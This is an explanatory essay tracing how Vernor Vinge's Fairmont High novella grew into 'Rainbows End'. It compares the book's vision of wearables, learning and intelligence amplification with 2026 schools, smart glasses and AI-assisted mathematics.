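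The adults are slower with new interfaces, but many of them know things that the children need, so "helpless" is also too strong. Juan's mother knows San Diego County and its data better than almost anyone. Miri believes her parents could intercept even a message passed by handshake in their house. Bertie has worked with retired Intel engineers in nursing homes, and he wouldn't bother if they had nothing to offer.

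Specialised training loses value quickly. In his essay, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. Luis Orozco's career fits this prediction well. His wife has protected herself by doing hundreds of small jobs, few of which depend on fashionable technology. Juan loves her but privately considers her business a dead end. He plans to learn the best new skills in days rather than years, and to start again whenever they become useless.

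This explains why Juan takes such a risk for so modest a goal. When William talks about small advantages changing the world, Juan protests that he doesn't want to change it and only wants a chance in it. For him, amplification is mainly a way to avoid falling behind. Vinge had felt something similar. He told von Thorn that in 1970 he could easily stay thirty years ahead of the man in the street, but by 2002 he had trouble staying eighteen months ahead.

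### Who benefits from Juan's memory?

The reviewer of the 1993 essay worried that amplified individuals might form an elite. Juan is amplified, but he hardly belongs to an elite. Bertie has more power than Juan, and as far as anyone knows he takes no drug. He gets his advantage from other people's abilities, including some he has arranged to improve.

On the afternoon before the canyon trip, Bertie is already discussing how his team will use Juan's "magic memory". Juan dislikes the phrase but says nothing because he wants to stay on the team. After Juan confesses in the canyon, Miri asks whether Bertie is his friend only because Juan is such a good tool. Juan denies it, not very convincingly. Bertie also introduces few of his friends to one another. Juan suspects that Bertie regards his contacts as property someone might steal and is afraid they would leave him out.

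In his essay, Vinge saw a similar danger in software for running groups. He thought it could help a team concentrate on a shared project, but that in politics it would simply "enforce the power of the persons making the rules". Bertie's groups are nominally teams, but he decides who joins, what members know about each other and when they have to leave. Juan and anyone who uses the biodegradable nodes benefit from the arrangement, but Juan takes all the medical risk and Bertie chooses most of the problems.

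William tells Juan that the talent is his own, however he came by it, and that he doesn't owe it to anyone. Juan seems to accept this, since he calmly ignores Bertie the next morning. But he still needs more pills, and Vinge never says who will supply them.

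## How did the story become Rainbows End, and how does its picture compare with 2026?

Vinge told Locus in 2008 that *Rainbows End* had taken him about five years, so he must have started it around the time "Fast Times at Fairmont High" came out. In July 2004 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum printed a short story, *Synthetic Serendipity* (2004), which Strange Horizons later described as an extract from the novel. Tor published the novel in May 2006, and Boing Boing (2007) announced that Vinge had put the text online for free.

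The novel is set around 2025, near enough that something like part of its plot happened while Vinge was writing it. In the book, a company digitises a university library by shredding the books. Vinge had been working on this idea for some time when he heard that Google was scanning libraries, so he changed the emphasis and included a conversation in which one character thinks the job has already been done and another explains why it still matters.

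### From one version to the next

Wearables, network nodes and consensus imagery work much the same way in Rainbows End as in the novella. The parcel depot in the east of the county is still there too, and Robert Gu, the main character, drives past it and thinks he may be hearing artillery. Vinge changed the people and the school much more.

| | Novella (2001) | Short story (2004) | Novel (2006) |
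|---|---|---|---|
| Main pupil | Juan Orozco, average, with a drug-enhanced memory | Mike Villas, nearly failing maths | Juan Orozco, on the vocational track |
| Older pupils | William, a former English professor | Dr. Xu, an engineer, and others | Robert Gu, a poet, Dr. Xiang, an engineer, and others |
| What young and old do together | Search a canyon for mice | Build tiny flying machines | Prepare a composition for Parents' Night |
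| Who recruits the pupil | Bertie | "Big Lizard" | "Big Lizard", backed by "Rabbit" |

Between the novella and the novel, Vinge moved his attention from the school's successful pupils to the ones it was having trouble with. In the novella, Juan and Miri are classmates who can both solve very hard maths problems. In the novel, Miri attends the junior high school, while Juan is on a vocational track that she dismisses as "a few old people and lots of teenage dumbheads". He is mediocre at maths and can barely write.

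Vinge also added many more old people. William had already enrolled at Fairmont in the novella, but readers mainly see him on the canyon trip. In the later versions, a whole group of retrained adults sits in class with the teenagers, and neither side likes it. Medicine has mostly restored the adults' health, but their skills are out of date. Those who caught up are rich and don't need Fairmont. The rest include a former university administrator named Blount, who refused to learn to use a wearable because he thought it was beneath him.

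In *Personal computing* (2026), the novelist Cory Doctorow, who knew Vinge well, recalls suggesting to him that the singularity was really an analogy for getting older. In his account, a technically minded person stops keeping up and concludes that the technology must have passed human understanding. Vinge laughed and said Doctorow wasn't wrong.

### Ms. Chumlig's class

Mike Villas, the pupil in "Synthetic Serendipity", thinks of himself as a failure. On the way to school, he and his friends the Radner twins sneak into an amusement park using a doctored network node. A player appearing as a huge lizard catches him, but instead of reporting him, it offers him money to befriend the old people at Fairmont.

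His first class is Search and Analysis, with Ms. Chumlig. The pupils all want to be coordinators, who bring other people together to solve problems, because coordinators get the fame and money. She warns them that few people do only that. She says they have to understand the results of their searches, even if searching seems simple, so "you've got to know something about something". This takes a special kind of preparation, which she calls "study", and it means keeping up the subjects in which they got C's.

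She then shows them how to turn the results from answer boards into better questions. On these boards, people with similar interests work on problems together, usually without pay. Mike realizes that even the best interface couldn't help someone who joined a genetics board without knowing what a ribosome was.

Dr. Xu, who has doctorates in physics and electrical engineering, asks what happens if people try their hardest and it isn't good enough. Chumlig hesitates, then says that everyone has some special talent and should build on it, because people who can contribute answers will get answers in return. Her reply is kind but doesn't quite address the problem, since talents can lose their value and Xu thinks hers has.

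That afternoon, in shop class, Mike finds Xu reading the parts catalogue on a laptop. Its museum section includes a chip she designed. She retired from Intel in 2005, never had dementia, and has recovered the energy she had at sixty, but she can't understand a current technical paper. Mike makes her screen show a rough version of what he sees. She notices some little wings and says they don't look very stable. This surprises him, because he hadn't thought she could see that on her screen. He offers to handle the stability if she can match a power supply to the wings.

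Mike runs simulations with standard software while Xu prods the wings with her fingers and works out how to drive them. They soon have five possible designs, and he shows her how to program the class's fabricator to make a couple of dozen variations at once. They throw handfuls into the air, and every one crashes. After three more rounds of improvements, all of them fly. Xu tells Mike that he solved the stability problem in less than an hour, when she would have needed days just to set up the simulations. Mike, who is nearly failing basic maths, says it's easy with the right tools. Xu has worked out the power without any online computation.

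This is a more convincing picture of amplification than the novella's maths exam, because Vinge shows who contributes what. Xu's experience is also useful beyond her own project, as when she sees at a glance that another team's machines have too little power for their weight. But Vinge doesn't explain why ready-made software could handle the stability and not the power supply. If it could do both, Mike would have needed Xu much less.

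The Radner twins have their shop class project delivered from Vancouver and get an A for it. Their teacher, Mr. Williams, doesn't check where it came from or ask them to explain it. One of the twins admits that explaining it would have been a problem.

On the way home, the twins pass on gossip that Chumlig still teaches at a better school, where three of her pupils have just won fellowships, but for some reason she hasn't taken the credit. Mike compares the Lizard's English with hers and realises that she is the Lizard. She has been paying him so that he would discover he can help people. He had always thought that the best thing to be was a top coordinator. Now it occurs to him that some people also help others over years, and the story ends with the word for them, "teachers".

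### What happens to these scenes in the novel

Vinge reused most of this in *Rainbows End*, with new names and many small corrections. Xu, now called Xiang, retires in 2010 instead of 2005. In the ribosome example, which is now more exact, someone might waste months on a genetics board by thinking that transcription (copying DNA into RNA) is a kind of translation (building proteins).

The joint flying machines are gone, however. In the matching scene, Juan helps Xiang find the specifications for some parts, and she starts building something he doesn't understand, which turns out to be a modified tray for sliding objects around. Robert Gu takes it from her, bends it further, plugs it into the mains and uses it to fire metal beads through the front of a parked car. He is sick of parts stamped "no user-serviceable parts within". Inside the car he finds more sealed boxes with the same label.

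In *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (2006), Vinge said this wasn't much of an exaggeration even then. A car owner who wanted to do more than change the oil usually had to communicate with the car's computer, and the manufacturer might not allow it.

Robert has much the same medical history as William but a far worse character. He is 75, was once a celebrated poet, and has recovered from Alzheimer's disease looking about 17. Like William, he has lost his gift for words. He has gained an unwanted talent for maths and machinery. When Miri offers to teach him to use a wearable, he makes her cry, and his son tells him to leave the house by the end of the semester. When Juan suggests working together, Robert calls him a young fool.

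Robert and Juan do team up after the episode with the car. Robert teaches Juan to write, and Juan teaches Robert to use the wearable and its graphics. By the last weeks of term, Juan can write complete sentences on purpose, and Robert is making imagery that he thinks is beautiful. This is slower than building a flying machine in an afternoon, but both of them learn a new skill. In the short story, it isn't clear that Mike knows any more about stability after the lesson than before it.

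Final exams are still hard and still limit what pupils can get from other people. Even Chumlig's exam restricts use of the network. The school uses a proctoring service, and Juan warns Robert that although some pupils may be able to fool it, "there's a lot more who only think they can". Robert works harder than ever before and finishes with a 2.6 average, between a C and a B.

The novel also has a more drastic shortcut than Juan's pills. Just-in-time training combines a drug-like treatment with intense exposure to data, and can teach someone a language or profession in under a hundred hours. During a war with China, the American military used it to train 100,000 recruits in Chinese languages and other specialties, and many suffered lasting damage. Carlos Rivera, a librarian who had the treatment, sometimes gets stuck speaking Mandarin and can't tell whether he is speaking English. Juan might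 reasonably think his pills are worth the risk, but Rivera's case makes taking that kind of risk look much worse.

Chumlig's scheme is also less innocent. Readers learn early that she is the Lizard and that she depends on a figure called Rabbit, who is building a network of contacts for a group of foreign intelligence officers. Rabbit wants access to San Diego's biology laboratories, where one of those officers, Alfred Vaz, is secretly developing mind control. Robert is valuable because his son and daughter-in-law are Marine officers. Rabbit promises to restore his ability to write poetry, and in return Robert plants a device in the family bathroom. The stranger who brings people together for their own reasons in "Synthetic Serendipity" turns out to be a good teacher, but in the novel the same methods serve people unknown to both Juan and Chumlig.

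Rabbit resembles Bertie, and boasts that his real skill is bringing together other people's knowledge. Some characters suspect that he is an artificial intelligence, but Vinge told Farrell that the text contains no sure answer. Vinge hoped to explain Rabbit in a sequel and follow up on the laboratory mice that escape at the end of the novel. He never published a sequel, so neither book resolves these two mysteries.

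### Who took up the ideas

Researchers and game designers both noticed Vinge's San Diego. *Introduction to Wearable Computers*, a 2003 tutorial by Thad Starner of Georgia Tech and Bradley Rhodes of Ricoh Innovations, listed the novella first among several works of science fiction that offered good scenarios and motivation. Both men had spent years building wearable computers. They also described the fiction as "based on current research", so some of the influence had already run from research to fiction. Their slides trace the idea of combining human and machine abilities back to Douglas Engelbart and J. C. R. Licklider in the early 1960s.

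The same tutorial shows how far ahead Vinge was looking. One of the wearables it presents had a 266 MHz processor, and users typed on a one-handed keyboard. Starner and Rhodes also warned that sensing was easy but working out what a user wanted was hard. A computer could detect that its owner was talking but might not be able to work out what information would help. Vinge's children mostly avoid this problem by becoming very good at telling their clothes what they want.

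In September 2002, mssv's post *Fast Times at Fairmont High* singled out the novella's idea that film studios would provide only the "seeds" of a film and let everyone else create the content and act in it, which the blogger hadn't come across before. In *Rainbows End*, fans build and maintain entire worlds, and their creators collect tiny royalties.

In 2026, Doctorow wrote that a surprising number of designers of alternate reality games, which mix a fictional story with real places and media, cited *Rainbows End* as their inspiration, along with *Dream Park*, a 1981 novel by Larry Niven and Steven Barnes. Doctorow doesn't name the designers, and he was a friend of Vinge's, but he knows the field and the claim is plausible. However, it concerns entertainment, and there is much less evidence that anybody has copied Fairmont's exams.

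In his review *Vinge's Singular Vision* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), Stewart Brand asked whether the novel would influence technology. He pointed out that Vinge had done this before with "True Names", his 1981 novella about a shared virtual world, which became a favourite among programmers.

### The equipment in 2026

The year in which *Rainbows End* is set has now passed, and few people wear anything like Juan's clothes. The nearest products are smart glasses. In September 2025, Meta began selling a pair with a small screen in one lens and a wristband that detects muscle signals, so the wearer can control them with slight finger movements similar to Juan's gestures. But the screen fills only a small part of the view, and it can't put a castle on a hill and keep it there while the wearer walks past. Pupils can join a lesson by video, but their classmates see them on a screen rather than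 in the next chair.

Colin Harvey, who reviewed Rainbows End for Strange Horizons, thought the novel felt as if it were "set twenty years too early" because Vinge underestimated how much people resist change. He was right about the date, at least for the wearables. But resistance may not be the main reason, since nobody has yet sold a contact lens that can do what Miri's does.

Vinge's shredded library proved more accurate, though he considered it one of his less realistic ideas. He told Locus that no real librarian was suggesting it, but joked that it would solve one copyright problem because only one copy would still exist. In June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, the American judge William Alsup described how the AI company had bought millions of printed books, had them cut up and scanned, and thrown away the paper. He ruled that this scanning was lawful, largely because each digital copy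 replaced a printed one. Anthropic was collecting books to train AI, a different purpose from that of Vinge's shredders.

### Schools and generative AI

Fairmont expects pupils to use every tool they have, and takes the tools away only for particular exams. By contrast, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, so it would include eighth-graders like the novella's Juan. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for everyone.

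These bans are narrower than the naked exam because pupils can still use ordinary computers and the internet, but they apply to learning as well as testing. Mr. Alcalde wanted his pupils to be able to manage without their tools for a while, whereas the two districts don't want most or all of their pupils to start depending on this tool.

Research hasn't yet settled who is right. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Pupils generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

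The Radner twins clearly belong with the pupils who had the work done for them. Juan and Robert are closer to the other group, since each explains things to the other and then makes him practise. Mike is harder to place, because his software solves the stability problem while he chooses the designs and judges the results. He may be learning to manage projects like this without learning any of the maths, and a school would have to decide whether that was enough. Chumlig would probably say it wasn't, because Mike would still have to know something about something.

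### When the software does the mathematics

With the AI of 2026, a junior high class could presumably answer most of a Putnam paper. This removes Finney's objection to the exam results, but it doesn't help Vinge's story much, because the children could get full marks by giving the questions to the AI, and Ms. Wilson would learn very little about them.

The best AI can now do far harder mathematics than that. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude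 far outpaced me near the finish line".

The beginning of that account would fit well into Vinge's fiction. An expert with a powerful tool takes on a problem that neither might have solved alone, and the expert's knowledge matters because he can direct the tool. Mike could hardly have given Claude the same guidance. But Vinge's characters normally stay in charge of the thinking. In the canyon, somebody still has to set up the ventilation problem for the computer, and Xu and Mike use simulations to test designs they have chosen. Alpöge, by contrast, was a professional mathematician working on his own subject, and by the end the software was ahead of him.

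Rabbit may be the most powerful mind in the novel, but he gets his results by finding the right people and persuading them to cooperate. In the review *Rainbows End*, Stoddard (2006) included the amplification of human intelligence through networking among the technologies Vinge had extrapolated from the present. Claude, by contrast, supplied much of the mathematics itself. If AI can increasingly do that, a coordinator will need fewer people, and Chumlig's promise that everyone has something to contribute will be harder to keep.

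Vinge hadn't ruled this out. He told Farrell that large numbers of people working together through the internet had come to look like a more plausible path to the singularity, but that the other routes were still open and he didn't know which would come first. He also said that if somebody "got AI right", the change "might look abrupt". In *Rainbows End* he described the gradual path, which people could see coming years ahead. The proof is therefore consistent with his ideas about the singularity, but it makes his fictional world look old-fashioned, because its people worry constantly about falling behind one another and much less about falling behind their software.

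His dates for the singularity, 2005 to 2030, have held up better. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to what Vinge meant, though he might have insisted on a mind that was better in kind, not only in performance. The forecast could be wrong by a few years and still fall within his range. If it is roughly right, and Finney was right to place the novella in the late 2020s, real students Juan's age may take their exams after the singularity has begun.
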